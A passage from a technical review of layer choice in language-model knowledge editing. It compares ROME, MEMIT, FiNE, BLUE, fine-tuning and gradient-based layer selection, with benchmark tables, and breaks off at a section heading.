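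The models differ, and having a model generate an answer freely is a stricter test than supplying the answer. Yang and colleagues trained every editor with an end-of-text marker after the answer, so extra text after a correct answer is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

On zsRE and WikiBigEdit, WISE's paraphrase scores are not far below its edit success, so it seems to have failed more at producing the new answers at all than at carrying them over to reworded questions. On CounterFact, paraphrase scores fall further below edit success, especially with Mistral-7B, because the test puts unrelated text before the question.

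Choosing between memories can also fail. One version of WISE keeps several side memories and uses the one with the highest score. After 3,000 edits to LLaMA-2-7B, it averaged about 60 on edit success and generalisation. If it had always chosen the right memory, it would have reached 75 and 70 respectively.

### Where fine-tuning works best

The strongest recent case for editing late layers comes from ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues argue that editing papers had tested fine-tuning badly, by training on each fact until the model learned it and then moving on to the next. Later facts overwrote earlier ones. Standard training instead makes several passes over the whole set of facts. With 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, switching to standard training alone raised one fine-tuning editor's success from 75.3 to 99.7 and its paraphrase generalisation from 67.2 to 91.8.

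They then used 1,000 zsRE facts to look for the best place to train. At every layer of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, they separately trained five parts: the whole layer, its attention, its MLP, and the MLP's up-projection and down-projection. This gave 160 places to test in Llama-3-8B.

Edit success was nearly perfect at almost every layer. Paraphrase generalisation was highest in early layers, roughly 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. General ability, measured with tests of mathematics, knowledge and translation, also peaked early and late, but the late peak was higher. Both measures were lower between these peaks, in the middle layers where ROME works well in GPT-2 XL.

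The two peaks may help explain why Meng and colleagues chose such different layers for plain fine-tuning (layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J), although the models and measures differ.

Counting from 0, Yang and colleagues chose these places for their own method, LocFT-BF:

- the down-projection of layer 22 in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers
- the whole of layer 23 in Mistral-7B, which also has 32
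- the down-projection of layer 6 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28

They generally advise training the down-projection in a later layer. Editing an early layer worked best in Qwen2.5-7B, but they report that later layers still gave strong results there. They also tested Qwen1.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that was not in the sweep. Editing its layer 20 gave an edit success of 96.3 and lowered general ability from 47.1 to 45.6, but paraphrase generalisation was only 40.7.

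The advice to edit a late layer depends on which measure matters most. Yang and colleagues put general ability first because they expect extra training examples to improve weak generalisation. Someone who trains on a single wording and cares most about generalising to paraphrases would have reason to choose an early layer instead.

The sweep also omits the usual specificity test, which checks whether an edit leaves neighbouring facts unchanged. An edited model can keep its scores in mathematics and translation while giving wrong answers about other landmarks in Seattle or the Space Needle's architect. The late peak is therefore where fine-tuning disturbs general skills least, but it may not be where fine-tuning best preserves neighbouring facts.

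Fine-tuning may not require choosing a layer. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) trained only on the tokens of the new answer and added extra training examples, without tailoring the procedure to a particular model. Their method matched or beat specialised editors when making many edits at once. But Yang and colleagues found that training all parameters or several layers worked poorly and damaged general ability. The extra examples may explain the difference, since Yang and colleagues used only one question per fact in their later sweep.

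### The last three layers

The clearest evidence against late edits concerns only the very end of the model. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, introduced FiNE, an editor that changes a few neurons instead of a whole matrix. A neuron here is one dimension of the MLP's expanded vector, together with its column of the down-projection. For an answer token $t$, neuron $i$ gets the score

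$$c_i = q_i\,(W_u W_{proj})_{t,i}$$

where $q_i$ is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt and $W_u$ is the model's output matrix. The score is high if an active neuron pushes the output directly towards the answer. FiNE picks the five highest-scoring neurons for each answer token and trains an addition to their columns.

This rule favours later layers because it gives little credit to neurons whose output needs more processing before it leads to the answer. In Pan and colleagues' examples, the chosen neurons are mostly in layers 17 to 21 of 28 in GPT-J and layers 21 to 28 of 32 in the Llama models. FiNE therefore also edits mostly late layers, but it freezes the last three because Pan and colleagues consider them closely tied to general language ability.

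They tested this on WikiCounterfact by removing the freeze on the last three layers. The first number in each cell is the result with those layers frozen, and the second is the result without the freeze.

| Model | Edit success | Other names for the subject | Subject's other properties | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8 / 99.7 | 90.6 / 92.4 | 84.2 / 78.4 | 546 / 451 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 99.9 / 99.3 | 89.8 / 89.9 | 92.6 / 75.5 | 548 / 408 |
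| LLaMA-3-8B | 100.0 / 100.0 | 89.6 / 91.2 | 90.5 / 78.8 | 567 / 411 |

Edits succeeded with or without the freeze, but without it the models changed more of their other answers and repeated themselves far more. FiNE penalizes repeating the new answer, and removing that penalty lowered LLaMA-2-7B's fluency by 16 points with the freeze and by 57 without it. A neuron near the output affects the next word almost directly, with few layers left to correct it, so it could easily cause repetition such as "Los Angeles Los Angeles". The fluency measure mainly detects repetition, so the experiment is weaker evidence about broader language ability.

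Other late layers did well. Pan and colleagues also restricted FiNE to one layer of LLaMA-2-7B at a time.

| Layer | Other names for the subject | Subject's other properties | Other valid answers | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.7 | 80.2 | 64.1 | 571 |
| 10 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 67.6 | 556 |
| 15 | 86.9 | 90.7 | 70.4 | 550 |
| 20 | 87.3 | 92.9 | 68.6 | 542 |
| 25 | 85.8 | 95.4 | 72.9 | 556 |

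Edit success was at least 99 in every row, so the high specificity at layer 25 doesn't come from failed edits. This result agrees with the earlier finding that edits at later layers preserve more of what the model knows about the edited subject. Fewer than 1% of the specificity prompts are about a different subject, so the table cannot show whether knowledge about other subjects is preserved equally well.

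Some of FiNE's specificity comes from the small size of its edits. It changes about 97,000 weights in LLaMA-2-7B, while ROME changes 45 million. When Pan and colleagues picked neurons at random, the score for the subject's other properties was still 89.4, compared with ROME's 49.1. The random choice mainly lowered the score for generalisation to other names, from 89.8 to 73.9.

Editing the last three layers also did worse in the multimodal comparison. It scored 70.90 on fine-grained generalisation (questions about the same image that depend on the edited fact), compared with 75.01 for the traced layers and 76.25 for layers chosen separately for each input.

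The model in this comparison is probably not Gemma3, although the table's caption gives that name. All five scores for the last three layers are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for MEND on InternVL3.5, whereas MEND's fine-grained generalisation score on Gemma3 was 47.00. The result therefore should not count as evidence about late layers in Gemma3.

The method that chooses layers for each input considers only the second half of the model. It projects the last token's vector onto the vocabulary before and after each MLP, and picks the layers that most increase the log-probability of the new answer. It works better than editing the last three layers, which suggests editing somewhat earlier within the second half, but this doesn't show how editing the first half would compare.

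## Spreading an edit over several layers, and making many edits

Unlike ROME, MEMIT spreads each edit over several neighbouring layers and can write thousands of facts in one pass. These two features are independent, so MEMIT's good results do not by themselves show that spreading an edit helps.

### MEMIT step by step

To choose the layers for GPT-J, Meng and colleagues traced 501 facts and repeated the experiment of freezing the MLPs at the last subject token. They picked layers 3 to 8 of 28 (counting from 0), where freezing made the most difference. The usual ranges in other models, also counting from 0, are 13 to 17 in GPT-2 XL, 6 to 10 in GPT-NeoX, and 4 to 8 in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8B. But *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses layers 5 to 10 for a LLaMA model.

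For each fact, MEMIT first computes a target for the residual stream at the last subject token, in the last layer of the range (layer 8 in GPT-J). It uses gradient descent to find a vector $\delta$ that, when added to the residual stream there, makes the model give the new answer. The target is $z = h^{(8)} + \delta$, where $h^{(8)}$ is the original vector. ROME searches for an MLP output instead, but MEMIT needs a target for the whole residual stream vector because several MLPs will contribute to it. In GPT-J, the search takes up to 25 steps and keeps $\delta$ shorter than three quarters of the original vector's length.

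MEMIT then works upwards from layer 3, changing one MLP at a time. At layer $l$, it asks the MLP to change its output for the fact by

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{z - h^{(8)}}{8 - l + 1}$$

The numerator is the remaining difference, because MEMIT reruns the model after each update to get the current $h^{(8)}$. The denominator is the number of layers left to edit, including this one.

For a batch of facts, let the columns of $R$ be these requested changes and the columns of $K_E$ the facts' keys at that layer. The weight change is then

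$$\Delta = R K_E^T\big(\lambda C + K_E K_E^T\big)^{-1}$$

Here $C$ is the average of $kk^T$ over keys from ordinary text, and the preservation weight $\lambda$ is 15,000 in GPT-J. Since MEMIT only penalises errors, the matrix does not quite deliver the requested change. For a single fact with key $k$, the part it delivers is

$$\frac{s}{1+s}, \qquad s = k^T(\lambda C)^{-1}k$$

If $s = 9$, the layer supplies 90% of what MEMIT asks for. If $s = 1$, it supplies half.

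The table works out the shares for GPT-J's six layers, as percentages of the full change $\delta$.

| Layer | Divisor | Every update lands exactly | Layer 3 delivers half | Every layer delivers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 3 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
| 7 | 2 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 15.0 |
| 8 | 1 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 22.6 |
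| Total | | 100 | 100 | 77.4 |

If every update produces exactly the change requested, each layer supplies a sixth of the total. If layer 3 falls short, the other five layers make up the difference. Only a shortfall at layer 8 is final, because no layer is left to correct it. If every layer delivers half of its request, the six together supply 77% of the change, whereas a single layer would supply 50%. Layer 8 then contributes almost three times as much as layer 3.

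These figures hold if a change made at layer 3 reaches layer 8 intact. In a real model, the attention and MLPs in between may strengthen or weaken it, which is why MEMIT measures the remaining difference again before editing each layer.

### Why a spread might do less damage

Meng and colleagues spread the change over several layers for two reasons. Their traces suggested that a range of MLPs recalls a fact jointly, and earlier research had found that models are more robust when an edit changes the weights less. Suppose that editing one layer alone would need an update of size 1, and that the keys in all six layers are alike. Splitting the edit equally then needs an update of size 1/6 in each layer, and the combined size is $\sqrt{6 \times (1/6)^2} \approx 0.41$.

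Spreading an edit equally over six layers averages the overlap between the edited key and another subject's key. This helps when the overlap differs between layers. If two names share a key in one layer and have no overlap in the other five, editing one name moves the other's vector by a sixth of the full change. Editing only the shared layer would move it by the full change. If the overlap is 0.6 in every layer, the six shares add up to 0.6 of the full change, the same as in a single-layer edit, so the smaller updates give the other subject's facts no extra protection. These figures follow from ROME's overlap formula if later layers do not react to the change, which is a simplification.

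Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT on five sets of layers in GPT-J, four from the traced region and one from the late MLPs. Using more layers improved edit success, generalisation and specificity, and the late set did considerably worse. They conclude that causal analysis matters to MEMIT's performance. But they tried only late layers outside the traced region, so an untraced range near the middle might have done just as well.

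### Separating the spread from the batch

MEMIT's main result is that it can write 10,000 CounterFact facts into one model.

| Model and editor | Edit success | Paraphrase | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |
| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 620.4 |
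| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 606.4 |

ROME's scores are at chance level, since each one only compares the probabilities of two objects. Its performance was already falling at 32 facts. But ROME made 10,000 updates to the same matrix one after another, while MEMIT calculated one update per layer for all the facts together. The difference between them could come from handling the facts together, from spreading the edit over several layers, or from both.

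To isolate the effect of spreading an edit, Gupta and colleagues ran MEMIT on one layer and on its usual range of layers. For single edits, spreading changed the combined score by less than half a point in all three models. In Llama-2-7b, it raised paraphrase generalisation from 91.7 to 98.0 but lowered specificity from 82.8 to 77.8.

Editing one layer was enough for batches of up to 4,096 facts in GPT-J, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 256 in Llama-2-7b. For larger batches, spreading the edit over several layers improved the results in the two GPT models but not in Llama-2-7b. Llama's limit may be low partly because Gupta and colleagues edited layer 5, whereas the later sweep by Yoon and colleagues found layer 1 best for single edits.

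Gupta and colleagues therefore object to comparing an editor that spreads its edits over several layers with one that does not. Spreading can hide how well an editor's own formula works. In Llama-2-7b, MEMIT did slightly better than EMMET when both edited one layer, but EMMET did slightly better when both spread their edits.

### The case against dividing the change

In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that dividing a change among layers itself causes errors. For 200 CounterFact facts, they added each layer's share directly to the MLP's output, without changing any weights. In Llama-3-8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, the first layer's share raised the new object's probability by less than 0.1, and only the last layer's share raised it by almost 1. When they calculated a separate change for each layer, each one raised the probability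 by close to 1.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. MEMIT is not designed for one share to produce the answer, and a fifth or sixth of a change should do little alone. The last layer's share did well because its divisor is 1, so that layer received the whole change in this test.

Their theoretical argument has a similar problem. They prove that

$$\|\Delta^{(l)*} - \Delta^{(l)}\| \le \big(\|R^{(l)*} - R^{(L)}\| + (L-l)\|R^{(L)}\|\big)\,\|Q\|$$

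where $L$ is the last layer of the range, $R^{(l)*}$ and $\Delta^{(l)*}$ are the change in output and the weight update that would complete the edit at layer $l$ alone, and $Q$ is the rest of the update formula. The bound grows with the distance from the last layer. But if every layer made its own complete edit, the model would receive the change several times over, as happened in Redundant Editing. A share that differs from a complete edit is not necessarily an error.

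Li and colleagues also claim that the error grows over a series of edits, because the editor has to protect more and more earlier keys. But in their formula those keys appear inside a matrix inverse, so adding more would usually make the bound smaller.

A more convincing experiment measured how much of the edit remained to be made at each layer. Li and colleagues went through the range from the first layer to the last, calculating a new change at each one until the loss was low enough. In Llama-3-8B, this calculation took 25 steps on average at layer 4, 11.1 at layer 5, 0.6 at layer 6 and none after that. In GPT-J, it took 10.5 steps at layer 3, 1.7 at layer 4 and almost none later. Two layers were therefore enough to insert the facts.

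Their method, BLUE (Boundary Layer UpdatE), edits only the first and last layers of the usual range and calculates a separate change for each. They tested it on 2,000 CounterFact facts in 20 consecutive batches of 100. The table cells show edit success, paraphrase generalisation and specificity.

| Model (specificity before editing) | Editor | Usual spread | With BLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (89.5) | MEMIT | 65.7 / 64.7 / 51.6 | 99.6 / 94.1 / 83.8 |
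| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 / 94.2 / 67.9 | 99.9 / 97.3 / 75.2 |
| GPT-J (83.1) | MEMIT | 98.6 / 95.5 / 63.6 | 99.7 / 96.9 / 74.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8 / 96.4 / 75.5 | 99.8 / 97.1 / 75.2 |
| GPT-2 XL (78.5) | MEMIT | 94.7 / 85.8 / 60.5 | 98.3 / 88.7 / 67.1 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.5 / 94.0 / 66.4 | 99.4 / 96.0 / 76.6 |

BLUE improved specificity by at least six points in every case except AlphaEdit on GPT-J. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 35.59% across four editors, overstates the usual gain. It averages relative changes, and for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B one measure of generated text rose from 6.58 to 32.29, which counts as a 391% improvement. AlphaEdit's average gain was between 0.03% and 4% on the three models.

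The largest gain in the table, MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, is the least certain. Li and colleagues copied the baseline scores from the AlphaEdit paper, so the two sets of results may differ in more than the layers edited. They also report identical scores on all five CounterFact metrics for BLUE with MEMIT and BLUE with PMET on this model, probably because of a copying mistake in one of the tables.

PMET is another reason to doubt that spreading the edit caused MEMIT's collapse. It also spreads its changes over five layers, but it divides the remaining difference by the square root of MEMIT's divisor, so the first layer supplies 45% of the change instead of 20%. Without BLUE, it scored 99.5, 90.8 and 76.1 in the same test of 2,000 edits.

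When Li and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts in one batch, BLUE raised MEMIT's edit success and generalisation in all three models, but lowered specificity by 4.6 to 9.1 points. In GPT-J, generalisation rose from 87.1 to 97.4 and specificity fell from 74.1 to 64.9. In this setting, BLUE seems to make stronger edits that also affect more neighbouring facts.

### Eight ranges in Gemma-2-2B

Few papers compare different ranges of layers using the same facts. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, compared eight ranges in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They used MEMIT to write the same 1,000 CounterFact facts into each range and chose layers 3 to 10. They plot the scores but do not give the numbers. They based their choice on both this comparison and a causal trace, in which layers 3 to 10 showed the largest gap between freezing the MLPs and freezing the attention. The comparison is therefore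 not an independent test of whether tracing finds the best range.

They also used a transcoder, which approximates MLPs with features that people can often interpret, to examine where a single edit becomes visible. After an edit moved the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, new features appeared at the last subject token in layers 7 to 10, and others appeared in late layers at the end of the prompt. MEMIT's edits began at layer 3, but even if each update had exactly its intended effect, only half of the change would be in place after layer 6. The pattern is consistent with a change that builds up across the edited layers, although the transcoder was also less accurate on the edited prompt.

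### Thousands of facts in one early layer

An editor can write many facts as one batch, one at a time, or in a series of batches. Yoon and colleagues compared these three approaches on layer 1 of Llama-3-8B, the best layer in their sweep of single edits. They used MEMIT and EMMET with batches of 16 to 4,096 CounterFact facts. Specificity fell most and edit success least as the batches grew.

Yoon and colleagues then wrote 4,096 facts in total, using different batch sizes. Four batches of 1,024 gave the best overall results. A single batch of 4,096 did worst on edit success, generalisation and the combined score, although larger batches generally preserved specificity better. They conclude that it is better to scale up with a series of smaller batches than with one huge batch.

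The preference for 1,024 facts per batch could partly come from tuning $\lambda$ at that size. In MEMIT's formula, $K_E K_E^T$ grows with the number of facts while $\lambda C$ stays the same, so a value tuned for 1,024 facts protects old outputs too weakly in a batch of 4,096. The choice of $\lambda$ had a large effect in the tuning results, where raising it from 10,000 to 50,000 improved specificity by 20 points and edit success by four.

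Layer 1 looks like a worse choice for editing many facts than for editing one. The table compares Yoon and colleagues' MEMIT results at layer 1 with Li and colleagues' MEMIT results for the usual range of layers.

| Layers edited in Llama-3-8B | Facts in the batch | Edit success | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 85.6 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 73.2 |
| 4–8 | 10,000 | 93.5 | 74.1 | 84.2 |
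| 4 and 8 (BLUE) | 10,000 | 99.3 | 93.8 | 79.3 |

With BLUE, layers 4 and 8 held almost ten times as many facts as layer 1 and still scored higher on all three measures. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the model and different settings. But the result fits the idea that keys in the first layers depend heavily on a name's last few tokens. One edited name may seldom resemble the names in its test prompts, but thousands of edited names will include many more with similar endings. A sweep of single edits would not reveal this, so someone who plans to make thousands of edits should compare layers using a realistic batch size.

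### Layer choice over a long series

Specificity also falls steadily when MEMIT writes facts one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used it this way to write 2,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J. Later edits erased about a third as many earlier ones with MEMIT as with ROME, though fewer of MEMIT's edits succeeded in the first place. Spreading each edit over several layers may have helped, but the two methods also use different formulas, and the paper tested the original ROME, which occasionally makes disastrous edits that the revised version avoids.

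Li and colleagues made 30 consecutive batches of 100 edits in Llama-3-8B, applying BLUE to different layers. Layers 4 and 8 worked best with all four editors, including AlphaEdit and two methods that limit how far edits disturb a model, RECT and PRUNE. The experiment tested which layers of the usual range to keep, so it provides little evidence about layers outside that range.

The same paper reports one test of a much later range, layers 30 to 34 of the 40 in Llama-2-13B. MEMIT reached an edit success of 79.2 and a specificity of 41.5, and AlphaEdit scored 52.3 and 50.5. BLUE raised AlphaEdit's edit success to 78.8 but lowered its specificity to 44.3. These results are poor, as one would expect if these editors need more layers after the edit, but there is no earlier range in the same model to compare them with, so the depth may not be the cause.

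### Loss of general ability

A long series of edits can damage skills unrelated to the edited facts. Li and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on six language tasks, including sentiment, grammar and general knowledge, while making 3,000 edits in batches of 100. With the usual spread over several layers, MEMIT, RECT and PRUNE destroyed almost all of the model's ability on these tasks. The BLUE versions of these methods largely preserved it, and AlphaEdit did so with or without BLUE.

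*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) found nearly the opposite for the two best-known editors. It measured perplexity and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last row gives the results of three runs.

| Edits | MEMIT, MMLU (%) | MEMIT, perplexity | AlphaEdit, MMLU (%) | AlphaEdit, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
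| 0 | 62.8 | 9.8 | 62.8 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 62.3 to 62.8 | 9.8 | 62.5 to 63.0 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 60.5, 61.0, 57.3 | 11.5, 11.3, 11.1 | 27.5, 24.5, 51.8 | 30.7, 1,766, 15.3 |

After 1,000 edits, two of the AlphaEdit runs scored about as well as guessing among four options, while MEMIT lost only two to six points. The contradiction suggests that an edited model's general ability depends heavily on how researchers set up the editor. For instance, when Li and colleagues added BLUE to AlphaEdit, they chose a different value of one AlphaEdit setting for each model to keep the calculations stable. A comparison of layers could be equally sensitive to such settings. The differences in scores did not appear at 100 edits, so a short test would have missed them.

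The paper mainly examines a subtler kind of damage, where the model becomes worse at judging which evidence to trust. To find out whether one layer was responsible, the researchers took MEMIT's finished updates and applied either one layer's update alone or all except one. Neither version came close to the full effect, and they attribute the damage to the combined update. MEMIT calculates each layer's update for a model that already contains the earlier ones, so removing one also leaves the later updates poorly matched to their inputs. The test therefore cannot show whether MEMIT would have done less damage if it had edited a different range of layers from the start.

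## Ways to pick the layer for a new model

A published layer number may not suit a new model, even a close relative of the one in the paper. The diffusion model Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, and both have 28 layers. But after measuring edits at different depths, Park and Jo chose layers 4 to 7 for Dream and layers 7 to 10 for Qwen2.5 (counting from 0). Someone with a new model therefore needs a way to choose the layer, and the available methods differ in what they require.

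| Procedure | What it needs | Main cost | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer sweep | Sample edits with test prompts | Repeating every edit at every layer | Measured scores for each layer |
| Causal tracing | Facts the model already knows | Many runs with noise for each fact | An estimate of where the model recalls facts |
| Gradient scores | Sample questions with new answers, sometimes also the old ones | One or two backward passes for each fact | One estimated layer for all facts |
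| Selection per edit | The edit itself | Extra computation for every edit | A separate layer for each edit |

### Measuring edits at every layer

Park and Jo swept a four-layer window through each model, one layer at a time, and repeated the same 500 edits in every window. A 32-layer model has 29 windows. They ranked the windows separately by edit success and paraphrase generalisation, then chose the window with the lowest sum of the two ranks, using edit success to break ties.

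This led them to choose layers 1 to 4 in Llama-3-8B, earlier than MEMIT's usual range of 4 to 8. The choice fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that layer 1 worked best for single edits in that model.

Park and Jo left specificity out of the criterion because the windows with the highest specificity tended to under-edit. This avoids favouring windows where edits fail, but the criterion then can't rule out a window whose edits disturb neighbouring facts. An alternative is to set minimums for edit success and generalisation, then choose the window with the best specificity among those that meet them.

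Adding ranks can also give tiny differences too much weight. Suppose three windows have these invented scores:

| Window | Edit success (rank) | Generalisation (rank) | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100.0 (1) | 60 (2) | 3 |
| B | 99.9 (2) | 50 (3) | 5 |
| C | 99.8 (3) | 70 (1) | 4 |

Window A wins, although C generalises ten points better and loses only 0.2 points of edit success.

For three further diffusion models, Park and Jo ran a smaller sweep with 100 facts and five windows, from layers 0–3 to layers 8–11. In LLaDA-1.5, edit success was 94% or 95% in four of the five windows. Generalisation was 59% at layers 4–7, which they chose, and 57% at layers 2–5. With 100 facts, a two-point gap could easily be chance, but choosing the wrong one of two such similar windows would make little difference. The larger risk is that a window beyond layer 11, where the sweep stopped, would have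 worked better.

The results of Datta and colleagues give a better idea of how many facts a sweep needs. They chose layers using roughly 100 facts from most datasets and 30 from WikiBio, and tested on the rest. Across their three models and five datasets, edit success was on average about 0.7 points lower at the chosen layers than at the layers that turned out best. The largest loss was 4.4 points, for Gemma3-12B on zsRE. When they chose by the overall score instead, no loss exceeded 0.7 points.

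A sweep of this size is practical for a small model. Testing 100 facts at each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers takes 4,800 edits. At about two seconds per ROME edit, that takes two hours and 40 minutes, plus the time for scoring. ROME and MEMIT also need a matrix $C$ for every layer in the sweep, and each one has 41 million entries in GPT-2 XL. One pass through the Wikipedia text can collect the keys for all the layers.

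Because many of the curves are flat, it may be enough to test every fourth layer and then the neighbours of the best one. The first few layers are worth testing individually, since a coarse sweep could skip an optimum like layer 1 in Llama-3-8B.

Causal tracing is not a reliable substitute for these measurements. Park and Jo compared the two across layers and found a rank correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Two other ways of locating facts, one based on gradients and one that sets MLP outputs to zero, agreed closely with tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream is not specific to tracing. Edits succeeded over a broad range of Dream's layers, and the ranking of windows with nearly equal results may be mostly noise.

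Both papers sweep dense models, in which every token goes through the same MLP in a layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has several MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Anyone sweeping such a model would have to test experts as well as layers, and check that the router still sends the subject's last token to the edited expert when the wording changes. Park and Jo leave larger mixture-of-experts diffusion models to future work. Yang and colleagues edited Qwen1.5-MoE at a single layer without a sweep.

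### Golden layers

A sweep produces one layer for all edits. Datta and colleagues argue that a single layer usually works well enough. They define golden layers as fixed layers where editing performs about as well, over a whole test set, as editing each fact at its own best layer.

To test this, they took each fact's highest edit success from their r-ROME sweep and compared the average of these scores with the average at the best single layer. In each cell below, the first number is for each fact's own best layer and the second is for the best single layer.

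| Model | zsRE | CounterFact | WikiRecent | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100.00 / 99.93 | 100.00 / 98.71 | 99.74 / 98.87 | 88.97 / 82.56 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 96.91 / 96.67 | 100.00 / 99.95 | 98.97 / 97.92 | 100.00 / 99.12 |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.97 / 97.63 | 100.00 / 100.00 | 99.91 / 97.89 | 92.96 / 85.38 |

They report no significant difference in five of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, including WikiCounterfact. Their table marks six, because it also includes LLaMA2-7B on CounterFact. Most of the other gaps are small, but on WikiBio the fixed layer scored more than six points lower in GPT-2 XL and Gemma3-12B.

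The size of the gap is more informative than the significance test. A fact's own best layer can never score below the fixed layer, because the fixed layer is one of the candidates. A non-significant result therefore means only that few facts scored lower with the fixed layer, or that the differences were small. The comparison is also demanding, since nobody knows each fact's best layer before trying them all. The fixed layer came within about two points of the best-layer score on three datasets, which is a strong result.

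However, this result covers only edit success. A fixed layer could install nearly every fact and still do more damage for some facts than another layer would.

### Whether golden layers depend on the data

Datta and colleagues conclude that golden layers depend on the model but very little on the data. As evidence, they show that the layers chosen from samples of all five datasets largely overlap with the best layers for each test set. This is a weak test, because one of the five samples comes from the dataset being tested.

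The best layer varies by dataset. In Gemma3-12B, the layer with the highest overall score ranges from 11 to 41. The claim can still hold in practice if scores differ so little between layers that a layer chosen on one dataset works well on another.

To check this, they also chose layers using only the other datasets. On average, edit success differed by 1.8 points from the result with a sample of the same dataset. That average hides some large losses on WikiBio, where the new answers are whole sentences:

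| Dataset used to choose the layer | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA2-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio | 82.56 | 98.35 | 85.22 |
| WikiRecent | 81.92 | 98.64 | 84.48 |
| WikiCounterfact | 74.84 | 98.51 | 85.22 |
| zsRE | 78.13 | 98.38 | 70.50 |
| CounterFact | 80.19 | 83.96 | 68.07 |

Using a layer chosen on CounterFact lowered edit success by 14 points in LLaMA2-7B and 17 points in Gemma3-12B. The overall score also depends on which dataset is used to choose the layer. In Gemma3-12B, swapping the layers chosen on zsRE and CounterFact lowered that score by 7.0 points on zsRE and 6.4 points on CounterFact.

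The sample for a sweep should resemble the planned edits, especially in the length of the answers. Mixing datasets may also guard against an unlucky sample. For Gemma3-12B on zsRE, for example, the layer chosen on WikiBio scored 97.54, while the layer chosen on a zsRE sample scored 93.28.

### Layer Gradient Analysis

To avoid the cost of a sweep, Datta and colleagues propose Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA), which estimates a golden layer without making any edits. For each sample question $Q_i$, it takes the model's old answer $K_i$ and the new answer $K'_i$, and computes the gradient of the loss $\ell$ for each. It then multiplies the two gradients within each layer and adds up the products over the sample:

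$$G^* = \arg\max_{L} \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\theta; Q_i \cup K_i)^\top\, \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\theta; Q_i \cup K'_i)$$

Here $\theta_L$ stands for the MLP weights of layer $L$, and $G^*$ is the layer with the highest total. One backward pass produces the gradients for every layer, so each fact requires only two backward passes.

A layer scores high if both gradients are long and point in similar directions. The reasoning is that a long gradient for the old answer indicates that the layer is involved in the old knowledge, and a long gradient for the new answer indicates that the layer can learn that answer easily.

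Datta and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about the size of the edit. Let $g$ and $g'$ be a layer's gradients for the old and new answers, and let $\phi = g^\top g'$ be its score for one fact. Suppose the edit $\Delta$ must lower the loss on the new answer by $\delta$ to first order, so $g'^\top \Delta = -\delta$. The smallest edit that does so points directly against $g'$ and has length $\delta / \|g'\|$.

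A product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so $\phi \le \|g\|\,\|g'\|$. If $G$ is the largest $\|g\|$ in any layer and $\phi$ is positive, it follows that

$$\|\Delta\| = \frac{\delta}{\|g'\|} \le \frac{\delta\, G}{\phi}$$

A higher score therefore lowers the ceiling on the size of the smallest edit. But the layer with the lowest ceiling need not be the one with the smallest edit, as an invented case with two layers and $\delta = 1$ shows:

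| Layer | $g$ | $g'$ | Score $\phi$ | Size of the smallest edit | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | 0 | 0.25 | none |
| B | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

LGA picks layer B, although layer A needs a smaller edit.

If the only aim were the smallest edit, one could rank the layers by $\|g'\|$ and ignore the old answer. Datta and colleagues tried this on WikiBio, and it gave the same scores as LGA in LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. In GPT-2 XL, however, the overall score was 49.37, against 73.26 with LGA. The bound doesn't explain why the old answer's gradient made such a large difference in that model.

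LGA also discards layers with unusually high or low scores before it chooses. By default, a layer counts as an outlier if its score is more than one interquartile range above the third quartile or below the first. LGA then picks the highest-scoring layer that remains, so the filter changes the choice only when it removes the layer that ranks highest under the bound.

The sign of the score is puzzling too. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a small gradient step towards the new answer also makes the old answer more probable, which does not fit well with a layer where an edit can easily replace the old answer with the new one. Perhaps layers with a high score help produce a general type of answer, such as city names, but that would need testing.

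Finally, the argument assumes a gradient step, but ROME calculates its update from a key and a value. The damage from that update depends on both its size and which other keys it overlaps with.

### How well the gradient methods choose

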